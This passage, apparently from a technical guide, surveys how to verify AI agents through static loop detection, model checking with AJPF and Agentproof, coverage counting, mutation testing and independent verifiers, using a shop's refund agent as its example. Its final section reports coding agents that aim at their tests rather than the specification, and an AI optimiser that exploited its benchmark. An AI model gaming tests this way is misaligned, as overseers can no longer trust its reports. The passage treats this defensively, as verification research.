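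An exit that depends on the model doesn't count as a limit either. In one program, bisheng, a loop continues as long as the model outputs a web search request. Each round lengthens the conversation and sends it back to the model. The code contains a "break" statement, but it ends only the inner loop.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and a language model (GPT-5.5) filtered these down to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of the 74, in 47 projects. Unlimited retries were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

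The filter's results vary between runs and between models. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis, the 340 candidates stayed the same, but the filter kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed loops in the second run and 60 in the third. With three other models, it kept between 41 and 54. The paper also describes no systematic human review of the 266 candidates that the filter removed, so some of them may be real loops. A team with one agent could skip the filter and read every candidate itself.

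To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers reviewed the additional alerts from two other methods, a coding agent and direct questions to a language model, and found seven. This search covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so it provides no estimate of misses in the other 6,285.

### Evidence around sensitive operations

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes AgentSecGraph. It starts instead with each operation that could do harm, such as running a command or writing a file, and collects the evidence around it. For example, three functions might contain the same command. One passes the agent's input straight to it, another overwrites the input with a fixed value, and the third accepts only values from an approved list. A search for the command alone can't distinguish them.

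AgentSecGraph found 23,866 candidate operations to inspect in 67 code repositories, most of which may be harmless. It found evidence that outside input could influence 41.15% of the operations, and evidence of a possible guard for 12.88%. The analysis may report guards that are inadequate and fail to recognise others.

AgentSecGraph had weak results for calls to external tools, the kind of operation that matters most to the shop. It recovered a link to an input for 11.28% of these calls and a possible guard for 1.37%. For file writes, it recovered a link to an input in 84.14% of cases. A refund that goes through a payment provider may well count as an external tool call.

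Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had protections or conditions of use that ruled out a vulnerability in the tests. The cases weren't a random sample, but they show why a path to a dangerous operation is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

### What defeats extraction

All these tools can miss behavior that is determined outside the source code. If the shop assembles the escalation agent's prompt from a database when a case arrives, a static tool can find the code that fetches the text but not the text itself. Someone could add a database entry instructing the agent to settle complaints with a refund, and the extracted graph would stay the same.

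Tools and routes can also depend on values that exist only during a run. LangChain's reference documentation explains that a step in LangGraph can return a Command object whose goto value names the next step. In *ToolNode returns Command.goto cause wrong graph in studio*, FlyingCarlos reported a program that ran correctly but had an incorrect automatically drawn graph because a tool chose the next agent this way. The suggested fix was to declare the possible destinations in the code. A checker should compare such a declaration with the values that goto can actually take.

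When IAL-Scan can't determine a target, such as one of an agent's tools, it marks the target as unresolved and adds no precise edge to the graph. This avoids false alarms, but the graph may omit real behaviour. To check the refund rule, the shop should assume that an unresolved tool list could contain the refund tool until someone shows otherwise. The shop can often settle the question by starting the agent and recording the tool list that the framework sends to the model.

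That record can go out of date if a tool comes from a remote server. The operator of an MCP server can change a tool's code or description without changing the shop's files. Text the server returns can also introduce new instructions during a run. A content hash can reveal a changed description, but it can't detect changes to code that runs on someone else's machine.

Barke and Murali point out that the extracted graph can become wrong after the check if the agent can rewrite its own prompt, plans or code. The shop can prevent this for the refund rule by denying the agent write access to its instructions and tool settings. If the agent needs that access, the shop has to extract the graph again after every change, before the agent can issue a refund.

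## Prove properties of the implemented agent

One bad route, such as the one from Escalate to Refund, is enough to show that the shop's agent has a fault, but proving that it has no such fault requires accounting for every run it could make. A model checker does this by examining every state the agent can reach. Agent Java PathFinder applies this method to the programs of BDI agents, and Agentproof applies it to the workflow graphs of LLM agents.

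### How a model checker works

A state contains everything that affects what can happen next, including the agent's current step, its beliefs and any messages waiting for it. A transition is a move from one state to another. If a customer may answer yes, answer no or never answer, the state in which the agent waits for the answer has three transitions out of it.

The checker begins with a list that contains only the initial state. It then repeats three steps:

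1. Take a state from the list and test whether it breaks the property.
2. Work out every state that can follow it.
3. Add to the list any of these states that are new.

If the checker runs out of states to explore without finding one that breaks the property, no reachable state breaks it. The search ends even for an agent that can run forever, as long as the number of states is finite, because a loop leads back to states the checker has already visited. If the checker finds a state that breaks the property, it reports the path that led there, called a counterexample, which developers can follow step by step to find the fault.

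For a rule about the order of events, the checker must also track what has happened so far. It does this with a finite automaton that follows the events and records only what the rule depends on. The checker then searches pairs of program and automaton states. A counterexample to a rule such as "after every confirmation, a refund eventually comes" is a path rather than a single bad state. After a confirmation, the path either enters a loop that never reaches a refund or ends without one.

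Many model checkers, including the widely used Spin, accept only models in their own language. Somebody has to translate the program first, and may make mistakes. A program model checker avoids this step by running the program itself in every possible way, which usually takes much longer than checking a model.

### How Agent Java PathFinder runs a BDI program

Java PathFinder is a program model checker for Java with its own virtual machine, the software that executes a Java program. When the program could continue in several ways, for example because two threads are ready to run, the virtual machine marks the point and follows one option. Later it returns to that point and follows the others.

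Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, extended Java PathFinder to BDI agents. Their version, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), works with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for beliefs, plans and intentions, and for the rules by which a reasoning cycle changes them. To check programs in another agent language, a developer builds an interpreter for it from these classes. This took about a week for SAAPL and two weeks for GOAL.

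A BDI version of the refund agent would go through these steps:

1. A translator turns the agents' plans into AIL objects, and a controller combines them with a Java model of the environment.
2. A scheduler picks an agent.
3. The agent performs one reasoning step, usually a full cycle of perceiving, updating beliefs, choosing a plan and acting.
4. The controller tests the basic statements in the property, such as whether the agent believes that the goods are back, and advances the property's automaton.
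5. If the resulting state is new, the search continues from step 2. Otherwise the virtual machine returns to the last choice with options left.

The scheduler described in *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) considers only agents that are awake, so an agent with nothing to do adds no pointless steps.

AJPF generally tests properties at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it can miss a belief that the agent adds and drops within one cycle. It also has to detect when two states are the same. If the program counts its own steps, each pass through a loop produces a new state, and the search may never end. Developers can mark such counters for AJPF to ignore, but they have to be sure that the agent's decisions don't depend on them.

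### Properties about beliefs, goals and actions

AJPF's property language has five kinds of basic statement:

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| B(*agent*, *f*) | The agent believes *f* |
| G(*agent*, *f*) | The agent has the goal *f* |
| I(*agent*, *f*) | The agent has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it |
| A(*agent*, *f*) | The last action that changed the environment was *f*, by this agent |
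| P(*f*) | *f* can be perceived in the environment |

Since G means "goal" here, the language uses □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The shop could state two properties:

□(A(main, refund) → (B(main, received) ∧ B(main, confirmed)))

□ ¬A(escalation, refund)

A plan that makes the escalation agent pay would violate the second property, and the counterexample would be the sequence of steps from the customer's request through the handoff to the payment.

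The first property can produce a false alarm because A(main, refund) stays true until another action changes the environment. If a customer withdraws the confirmation just after a proper refund, the agent drops its belief while A(main, refund) is still true, and AJPF reports a violation. The shop can avoid this by using the "weak until" form of the refund rule instead, with the agent's beliefs as its basic statements.

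The difference between B and P matters when the agent is wrong about the world. Suppose the environment model lets a courier scan a parcel as received at the customer's door. The agent then believes that the goods are back, so a refund satisfies a property written with B(main, received). The refund violates the same property written with P(received) if the model uses P(received) for the actual return.

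AJPF's language can't express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs, so the shop couldn't check whether the main agent believes that the escalation agent knows about a withdrawal.

### What AJPF verified, and how fast

Dennis and colleagues tested AJPF on small groups of agents. In one scenario, a manager offers tasks to other agents in turn and accepts the first volunteer. In another, agents bid in an auction. Some variants let losing bidders combine their money, so two bidders with 100 and 150 can together beat a bid of 200. The researchers verified that the manager eventually believes that its goals have been achieved, and that the highest bidder eventually believes that it has won.

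They also varied the property while keeping the program the same. With three agents available for one task, *g*, the searches had these sizes:

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has the goal *g* | 79 |
| Agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends *g* | 79 |
| *g* is eventually true in the environment | 106 |
| Agent 1 eventually believes *g* | 152 |
| Whenever agent 2 has the goal *g*, it eventually performs *g* | 281 |

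The first two rows suggest that whether a property is about goals or intentions makes little difference to the number of states. That number depends more on how the property combines "always", "eventually" and "or".

Even small searches can be slow. The researchers rewrote an older AgentSpeak program in Gwendolen, another BDI language, so that they could compare AJPF with earlier methods. Two robots collect and burn rubbish on a grid of 25 squares, and every method checked the same property:

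| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, after a translation from AgentSpeak | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Java PathFinder, with an earlier version of the system | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF needed about 1.4 seconds per state because a single transition executes many low-level Java instructions. Java PathFinder itself became faster between the two tests, so the last two rows don't show how much of the gain came from AJPF's design.

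### State explosion

In both the task and auction scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially as the researchers added agents. This growth, known as state explosion, affects model checking in general. The refund process has seven steps, so an agent that works on ten independent orders at once can be in any of 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) combinations of steps, not counting its beliefs and messages.

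Besides recognising repeated states, AJPF reduces the number by treating some stretches of code that other agents can't affect as single transitions, and by ignoring choices in the underlying Java code that make no difference to the agents. The shop could reduce it further by checking a single order, but it would have to show that orders don't interact, for example that the agent never refunds one order based on a confirmation for another.

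Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018), in *Two-stage agent program verification*, separated the slow part from the rest. AJPF runs the program once, records its states and transitions, and exports them to another model checker. Their test program was an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, with messages arriving in any combination. They checked that the agent never believes that something bad has happened, under an increasing number of conditions:

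| Property | AJPF alone | Export from AJPF | Check in Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 (most complex) | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Exporting saves almost no time when checking a single property, but it saves time when the export is reused for several. Checking the first five properties separately in AJPF took a total of about 80 minutes. Judging by the reported times, one export with all the necessary facts, followed by five checks in Spin, should take about 23 minutes. AJPF couldn't check the sixth property because it ran out of memory while building the property's automaton.

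Researchers still use AJPF, although *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) calls it particularly slow. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it with Gwendolen because it checks the program the agent will actually run, and because it does this before deployment, when a long search doesn't slow the agent down. Researchers have also used it for agents that have to follow ethical rules, as in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024).

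### Proving what the agent chooses

A proof about an agent's effects on the world needs a model of the world, and the assumptions in that model are easy to overlook. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) therefore proposes proving □B(*agent*, ¬bad), which concerns only what the agent believes, instead of the stronger □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

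The researchers first read the agent's program to find out which perceptions it can receive. The model checker then supplies every combination of them, so the result holds whatever information arrives. This makes the search larger, since ten perceptions that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations at every step. If a property fails only for combinations that can't occur, the user can add an explicit assumption that excludes them. For the shop, this might be "the warehouse never reports a return for an order that doesn't exist". A reviewer can question this assumption more easily than one hidden in a simulated warehouse. The researchers applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control.

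A proof that an agent acts correctly on its beliefs doesn't establish that those beliefs match the world. In an example from the two-stage paper, an unmanned aircraft has to evade other aircraft, but its sensor detects only 90% of potential collisions. AJPF can verify that the agent eventually evades whenever it believes that a collision is coming. To find out how often the aircraft evades, Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, and got a probability of 0.9. The aircraft fails to evade one potential collision in ten even though the agent's program has no fault. The 0.9 depends on the sensor figure that the researchers put in.

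### Agentproof's graphs and structural checks

An LLM agent has no plan library for a checker to execute, and nobody can run through every text its model might produce. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, check its workflow graph instead. Wang and colleagues recover a graph from source code, whereas Agentproof mainly reads the workflow object that the framework builds. It supports four frameworks:

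| Framework | How developers describe the workflow | How Agentproof obtains the graph |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Explicit nodes and edges | Reads them and infers each node's type from its tools and name |
| CrewAI | A list of tasks | Makes a node for each task and derives edges from the tasks' order and dependencies |
| AutoGen | Agents that take turns | Makes an edge wherever one agent may speak after another |
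| Google ADK | Sequences, parallel groups and loops inside one another | Flattens them into one graph |

Each node gets one of eight types, including tool, LLM, router and human. Agentproof then performs six structural checks:

| Check | Passes when |
|---|---|
| Exit reachability | The run can get from the start to every exit |
| Reverse reachability | Some exit is reachable from every node the run can get to |
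| Dead ends | Every node except an exit has an edge leading out |
| Router shape | Every edge out of a router carries the label "conditional" |
| Human gate | The graph contains a human step |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names its tools |

When a check fails on a path, Agentproof shows that path. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends replies. Agentproof reports the path from the start to the drafting step, where the run gets stuck.

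The refund agent would pass all six checks with the Escalate fault in place, because the extra edge leads to a valid node and every path still reaches End. A stricter version of the human gate requires a human step on every path to a sensitive tool. If Escalate has the type "human", this version accepts the faulty path and flags the correct one, which goes through ReturnReceived and Confirmed. The shop has to check its own rule to find the fault.

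### Turning the refund rule into an automaton

Agentproof turns each rule into a deterministic finite automaton, in which each event leads from the current state to exactly one next state. A rule that forbids a tool needs two states, "safe" and "violated". The refund rule needs five:

| Current state | After *received* | After *confirmed* | After *refund* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Received only | Confirmed only | Violated |
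| Received only | Received only | Both | Violated |
| Confirmed only | Both | Confirmed only | Violated |
| Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

From "Nothing yet", for example, a confirmation alone leads to "Confirmed only". Events that aren't in the table leave the state unchanged.

Agentproof's rule language can't express this rule directly. It has seven forms, such as "never *a*", "after *a*, eventually *b*" and "*a* until *b*", but no operator for the past and no way to write "no refund until". The form that looks closest is

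`tool:refund -> F tool:check_return`

which asks for the return check after the refund. One of the paper's sample policies has the same problem. Its label is "Deploy approval", but the formula, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, accepts an approval that comes after the deployment. According to the paper's description of the automaton, a run that deploys once and ends without approval doesn't count as a violation either, because only a second deployment before an approval does. A reviewer should therefore read the formula and not rely on the policy's name.

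The shop could add the five-state automaton to the tool. It could also delete ReturnReceived from the graph and check the rule `G !tool:refund` ("never refund"), then repeat the test with Confirmed deleted instead. If the agent can still reach Refund after either deletion, some path bypasses the deleted guard. The package's PyPI page, *Agentproof*, shows how to build a graph by hand, which makes this test possible.

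### Searching the graph and the automaton together

Seven nodes and five automaton states give 35 pairs. The search starts at Start with the automaton in "nothing yet". It follows every edge, advances the automaton when it enters a node, and records each new pair:

| | Node | Automaton state | Reached from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Nothing yet | |
| 2 | LookUp | Nothing yet | 1 |
| 3 | ReturnReceived | Received only | 2 |
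| 4 | Escalate | Nothing yet | 2 |
| 5 | Confirmed | Both | 3 |
| 6 | End | Nothing yet | 4 |
| 7 | Refund | Violated | 4 |
| 8 | Refund | Both | 5 |
| 9 | End | Violated | 7 |
| 10 | End | Both | 8 |

Only 10 of the 35 pairs are reachable. Pair 7 breaks the rule, and the last column leads back from it through pairs 4, 2 and 1. The counterexample, which Agentproof calls a witness, is therefore Start, LookUp, Escalate, Refund. The search examines shorter paths first, so no shorter violation exists.

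Refund appears in two pairs, one allowed and one a violation, so a search over nodes alone couldn't tell the two cases apart. Without the edge from Escalate to Refund, pairs 7 and 9 disappear. The remaining eight contain no violation, which proves that the changed design satisfies the rule. Agentproof advances the automaton when it leaves a node instead of when it enters one. This changes some of the pairs, but there are still ten and the witness is the same.

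### What Agentproof found

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, including two with dead ends and one in which agents took turns brainstorming with no way to stop. Ten of the 18 had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical defects, so they warn that these figures don't show how common such defects are in real agents.

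The figure for human steps needs particular care, because some tasks don't need a human step. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false alarm and the arguable cases left out. That implies three clear violations and six arguable ones among the ten flagged cases.

The researchers also wrote 15 rules about the order or absence of events and compared the combined search with 180 randomly generated runs. The search found every violation of the "never" and "eventually" rules that appeared in the runs, plus one on a path the runs missed. All 15 rules could be expressed in Agentproof's language, but the same people designed the language and chose the rules, and a refund rule from an outside shop could not have been expressed in it.

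The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. The paper gives no such timing for the combined search, which never exceeded 24 pairs in the 18 workflows. The number of pairs can't exceed the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for one simple rule. Combining rules takes more computation, because their numbers of automaton states multiply.

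### What each proof takes for granted

| | AJPF | Agentproof |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | It behaves in one of the ways that the Java model allows | It can't cause any step that is missing from the graph |
| Interpreter or framework | The deployed interpreter behaves like the one in the check | The framework follows only the edges in the graph |
| Language model | There is none, unless someone models its replies as choices | It can affect only which edge the run takes |

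AJPF executes an AIL interpreter, and its developers haven't proved that their GOAL interpreter matches the published definition of the language. When several plans apply, the AIL picks the first by default. If the shop deploys the agent on an interpreter that picks at random, the proof covers only some of the agent's runs. Deploying the agent on the AIL interpreter would remove this difference, but Dennis and colleagues concede that the standard interpreters are often more efficient and more up to date.

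Suppose a BDI agent uses a language model to decide whether "fine, whatever" confirms a payment. The checker can treat the model's output as a perception that may be yes or no, and prove that the agent never pays after a no. This proof holds for any language model, but it doesn't show that a yes was correct. Agentproof also guarantees nothing about the text a model produces.

In Agentproof's graph, a tool node produces the same event whatever the tool returns. If ReturnReceived is just a call to the warehouse, the proof shows only that the agent asked about the goods before it paid, not that they had arrived. Proving that the agent pays only after the goods arrive requires separate edges in the graph for the warehouse's two possible answers, and code that enforces them.

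### When the graph and the running agent differ

Xavier and colleagues prove that if the combined search finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule. The result applies to the running agent only if the graph includes everything the agent can do. In 27 test cases, the extracted graphs contained every node and edge in the hand-labelled ones, but the test cases were simplified stand-ins for framework code, so accuracy on real projects is unknown.

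Extraction could easily miss the Escalate fault. The shop's sample code uses the OpenAI Agents SDK, for which Agentproof has no extractor, so the shop would have to draw the graph itself. If it draws the escalation agent as a single LLM node, the search would find no refund there, because only tool nodes produce tool events. The seven-node graph reveals the fault because Refund is a separate node with an edge from Escalate.

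Agentproof can also assign the wrong type to a node. In LangGraph workflows, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It could therefore count an automatic step called "notify_human" as human approval and miss a real approval step called "manager_review".

The search can miss violations when a framework executes two branches of a workflow at once, because the paper defines a run as a single path through the graph. Suppose one branch refunds an item and the other exchanges it, and the shop has a rule against doing both. No single path contains both actions, so the search finds no violation, although every real run breaks the rule. The shop could catch this by adding nodes for the possible orders of the two actions, but this would make the graph larger.

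The graph can also include paths that the agent never takes. Agentproof assumes that a run may follow any conditional edge, so it may report a refund that a check in the code would block. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Before changing the code, the developers should try to reproduce the witness path in the running agent, using a test payment account.

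## Test the agent and know how much the tests cover

Reproducing a witness path with a test payment account is a test. The tester puts the agent in a chosen situation, lets it run, and compares what it does with what it should do. A test covers one run of the actual agent, while a proof covers every run of a model of the agent. The value of a set of tests therefore depends on how many different runs are possible and which ones the tests exercise.

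Developers of BDI agents found early on that there were too many cases to test them all. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, quotes a report on a steelworks agent system that had done very well in all its tests. The developers would still have had to test every steel recipe with every arrangement of the cooling boxes before releasing it.

### Counting the runs of a BDI agent

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates how many possible runs an agent's program has. It describes the program as a goal-plan tree. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, only one of which needs to succeed. Below each plan are its steps, which are actions or subgoals and must all succeed in order. A path is one complete sequence of successful and failed actions, ending when the top goal succeeds or fails.

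Let *s*(*x*) be the number of ways in which *x* can succeed and *f*(*x*) the number of ways in which it can fail. For a single action, both are 1. For a plan that does *x* and then *y*,

*s*(*x*; *y*) = *s*(*x*) · *s*(*y*)

*f*(*x*; *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *s*(*x*) · *f*(*y*).

Every way for *x* to succeed can combine with every way for *y* to succeed. The plan fails if *x* fails, in which case *y* never starts, or if *x* succeeds and *y* fails.

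Now take a goal with two plans, each of which can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. If the agent gives up when its chosen plan fails, the goal has 2*s* successful paths and 2*f* failed ones. Many BDI interpreters try the other plan instead. The goal then succeeds if the first choice succeeds, or if the first choice fails and the other plan succeeds. It fails only if both plans fail, in either order:

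successes = 2*s* + 2*fs*

failures = 2*f*².

With *j* plans, there are *j*! · *f* ʲ failures. The number of successes is the sum, for *i* from 1 to *j*, of *j*!/(*j* − *i*)! · *f* ⁱ⁻¹ · *s*, where *i* is the number of plans the agent tries and the fraction is the number of ways to choose and order them.

A small tree shows how fast this grows. The top goal has two plans, each plan has two subgoals, and each subgoal has two plans of one action each. The tree therefore has eight actions.

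| Part of the tree | Failed plan never replaced: successes | Failures | Failed plan replaced: successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subgoal | 2 · 1 = 2 | 2 · 1 = 2 | 2 · 1 + 2 · 1 · 1 = 4 | 2 · 1² = 2 |
| Upper plan | 2 · 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 · 2 = 6 | 4 · 4 = 16 | 2 + 4 · 2 = 10 |
| Top goal | 2 · 4 = 8 | 2 · 6 = 12 | 2 · 16 + 2 · 10 · 16 = 352 | 2 · 10² = 200 |

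The tree has 20 paths if the agent never replaces a failed plan and 552 if it does. Winikoff and Cranefield then add an action before, between and after the subgoals of each upper plan. These six actions bring the number of paths to 2,946.

Their larger trees follow the same pattern. The last column gives the largest number of paths possible in an ordinary program with the same number of statements, if it uses only sequences and if–else choices, with no loops.

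| Actions in the tree | Paths, failed plans not replaced | Paths, failed plans replaced | Most paths in an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 742 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10⁹ |
| 363 | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 776 | 7.6 × 10¹² | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹²³ |
| 627 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁹⁹ |

The comparison overstates how many paths an ordinary program usually has, because few come near the maximum. Among all 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is 4.4.

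These trees are artificial, with every branch the same shape, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a 57-goal workflow at the carmaker Daimler, which has alternative plans only at the lowest level. Even if each of those plans is a single action, the workflow has about 1.1 million paths without replacement and 1.6 × 10¹² with it. On a small test tree, the commercial BDI platform JACK produced exactly the 162 paths that the counting rules predicted.

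The counts assume that any plan may be tried at any point and that any action may fail. In a real agent, the conditions on plans rule out some of these combinations. Some interpreters, including Jason, don't replace a failed plan unless the programmer provides for it. But in most of these trees, a tester could discard all but a billionth of the paths and still have far too many to test.

Failed runs are especially hard to test. In the tree with 363 actions, if each action fails 5% of the time, the top goal fails in 72% of runs without replacement and 0.81% with it. Yet more than two thirds of the possible paths with replacement end in failure. A tester who waits for failures will see very few, so the test environment has to cause them, for example by making the warehouse system time out.

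### Covering every branch

Testing every path is a demanding standard, but Winikoff and Cranefield defend it because the effects of an agent's earlier actions remain in its environment. A plan can therefore behave differently after another plan has failed halfway, as when the second refund plan pays again after a timeout.

A weaker standard is branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, in any combination. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated how many tests this takes for the same four trees:

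| Actions or statements | BDI agent | Ordinary program without exception handlers, at most | Ordinary program with 1% exception handlers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

A team could run any of these test suites. The BDI agent still needs more tests than the ordinary program in most cases, but in the third row an ordinary program with exception handlers can need more. Turning off the replacement of failed plans greatly reduces the number of paths but has little effect on the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

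Three tests cover all eight transitions between steps in the refund agent's code: an ordinary refund, an escalation that ends with a person, and an escalation that leads to a refund. The third test exposes the fault. A tester who lists the transitions from the design finds only seven, covers them with two tests, and misses the fault. Testers therefore have to measure branch coverage against the implementation, including the tool lists.

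Branch coverage can miss a fault that appears only when two branches are taken in the same run. Suppose that after a timeout, the shop's agent reloads the order from an older copy, which restores a confirmation that the customer has withdrawn. One test includes a withdrawal without a timeout, and the agent correctly refuses to pay, while another includes a timeout without a withdrawal, and the agent correctly pays. Together the tests cover every branch, and both pass. Only a run with a withdrawal followed by a timeout reveals the fault. Winikoff therefore treats branch coverage as a minimum, and says there are arguments for the stricter standard in systems sensitive to history, such as agents.

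Even full path coverage says nothing about values. A refund of 127 pounds and a refund of 127 pence follow the same path.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests execute, but a test can execute a faulty line without failing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage correlates only weakly with the ability to detect faults when the number of tests is held constant. Mutation analysis measures that ability more directly. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught, leaving out those that behave just like the original.

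Suppose the shop has taken the refund tool away from the escalation agent and has three tests. In the first, the goods are back, the customer has confirmed, and the agent should pay. In the second, neither has happened and the agent should not pay. In the third, the case is escalated and should end up with a person. In each test, a script replaces the language model and generates requests for the actions the tester has chosen. With the real model, a test of the guard might pass only because the model never generated a request for an early refund.

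These tests cover every transition in the repaired code and both outcomes of the guard. They do badly on planted faults:

| Planted fault | Do the three tests catch it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks removed from the guard | Yes | |
| Return check removed | No | Confirmed but not returned |
| Confirmation check removed | No | Returned but not confirmed |
| "Returned and confirmed" changed to "returned or confirmed" | No | Either of the two above |
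| A confirmation of any order accepted | No | Two returned orders, one confirmed, refund requested for the other |
| Refund tool added to the escalation agent | No | Escalation in which the script requests a refund |
| The two checks made in the opposite order | No | None, because the behaviour is the same |

The suite catches one of the six faults that matter, so it scores 17%. Four more tests would raise the score to 100%, though only for these six faults.

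Mutation can also help a tester find a fault that is already in the code. If a mutant of the shop's original version deletes the refund tool from the escalation agent's list, all three tests still pass, which shows that none of them depends on the tool. A tester who then asks why the tool is on the list will find the Escalate fault.

For an LLM agent, the tester can also plant faults in prompts, for instance by deleting the sentence about confirmation. Testing these mutants requires the real model, because a script that replaces it doesn't respond to the prompt. The model's replies can vary, so the tester needs to run the tests repeatedly and compare the results statistically.

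### Generating inputs

All the tests so far are examples that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the tester writes down a rule that must always hold, and a program generates the inputs. For the shop, the program could generate random sequences of returns, confirmations, withdrawals, escalations and refund requests for two or three orders, and check the refund rule after every event. If the five kinds of event are equally likely, a refund request directly follows an escalation in one of every 25 neighbouring pairs on average. A few hundred short sequences would almost certainly include the faulty route, and many would include combinations that branch coverage doesn't require.

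Fuzzing is similar but focuses on strange inputs, such as a negative amount, an empty order number or a tool result that is cut off. It can find crashes without any specification, but it needs a rule to check in order to find a wrong refund.

Metamorphic tests check whether two outputs are related as they should be, which is useful when nobody can say what the right output is. For example, a tester may not know whether the agent should treat "fine, whatever" as a confirmation, but can still require the same answer when only the order number changes. These tests can reveal that the agent is inconsistent, but an agent that is consistently wrong passes them.

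### Tests by the author of the code

A coding agent can now implement a specification, write tests for it, fix whatever fails and report that everything passes. Sion and April describe three ways such a report can mislead.

The builder may work towards the tests instead of the specification, much as the AI optimiser of the key–value store exploited its benchmark.

The builder may also have misread the specification. Suppose the shop uses "the customer has confirmed" to mean that the customer agrees to the refund, but the builder takes it to mean that the customer has confirmed posting the parcel. The code then pays the refund after the wrong message, and the tests pass because the builder based them on the same misreading. More tests by the same builder would not help. A second agent may pick up the misreading if it reads the builder's code or notes first, or arrive at it independently if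 it runs on the same model. Sion and April compare this with an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

Or the builder may understand the specification perfectly and test only part of it. The code is then right, but a later change could break the untested part without any test failing.

### A separate verifier in two phases

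As a remedy, Sion and April propose a verifier that has no access to the builder's conversation. People first approve a "Verification Contract", which lists what the verifier must demonstrate for each requirement and by what means. The work then has two phases:

1. **Phase A, from the specification.** The verifier sees the specification and the names needed to call the program, but not the code. It writes tests, which nobody may change afterwards.
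2. **Phase B, from the code.** The verifier may now read the program and adds tests aimed at it, using mutation, property-based testing and fuzzing.

When a test fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that the behaviour violates. The builder doesn't receive the test itself, so it can't tailor the program to that test. The verifier never repairs the code. A person decides whether to release the program, based on a report that includes what remains unverified.

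To evaluate the two phases, Sion and April used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had language models from other companies write the other two. The services came with 46 planted faults, each of which passed a small set of visible tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either the same model in a fresh context or GPT-5.5. Sion and April gave the verifiers the specification directly, so the study didn't test the contract.

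| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected, average of the three services | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | none |
| Same model, Phase A only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Same model, Phase B only | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 70,000 |

Sion and April had registered their main comparison in advance. Of the 46 faults, the same-model verifier with both phases detected 11 more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often (*p* = 0.006). The advantage came from two services. On the loans service, both found the same 14 of 15 faults every time. In the documents service, two of the faults tied a payment key or a page marker to a login session instead of to the user. The builder's code handled both correctly, but the builder's tests caught neither fault in ten chances, while the verifier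 caught them in six.

The study shows that builders write incomplete tests. But the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so no shared misreading was observed, and the study can't show that a fresh context prevents one. The poor result for GPT-5.5 also doesn't settle whether a different model helps, because the study compares only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may be the weaker tester.

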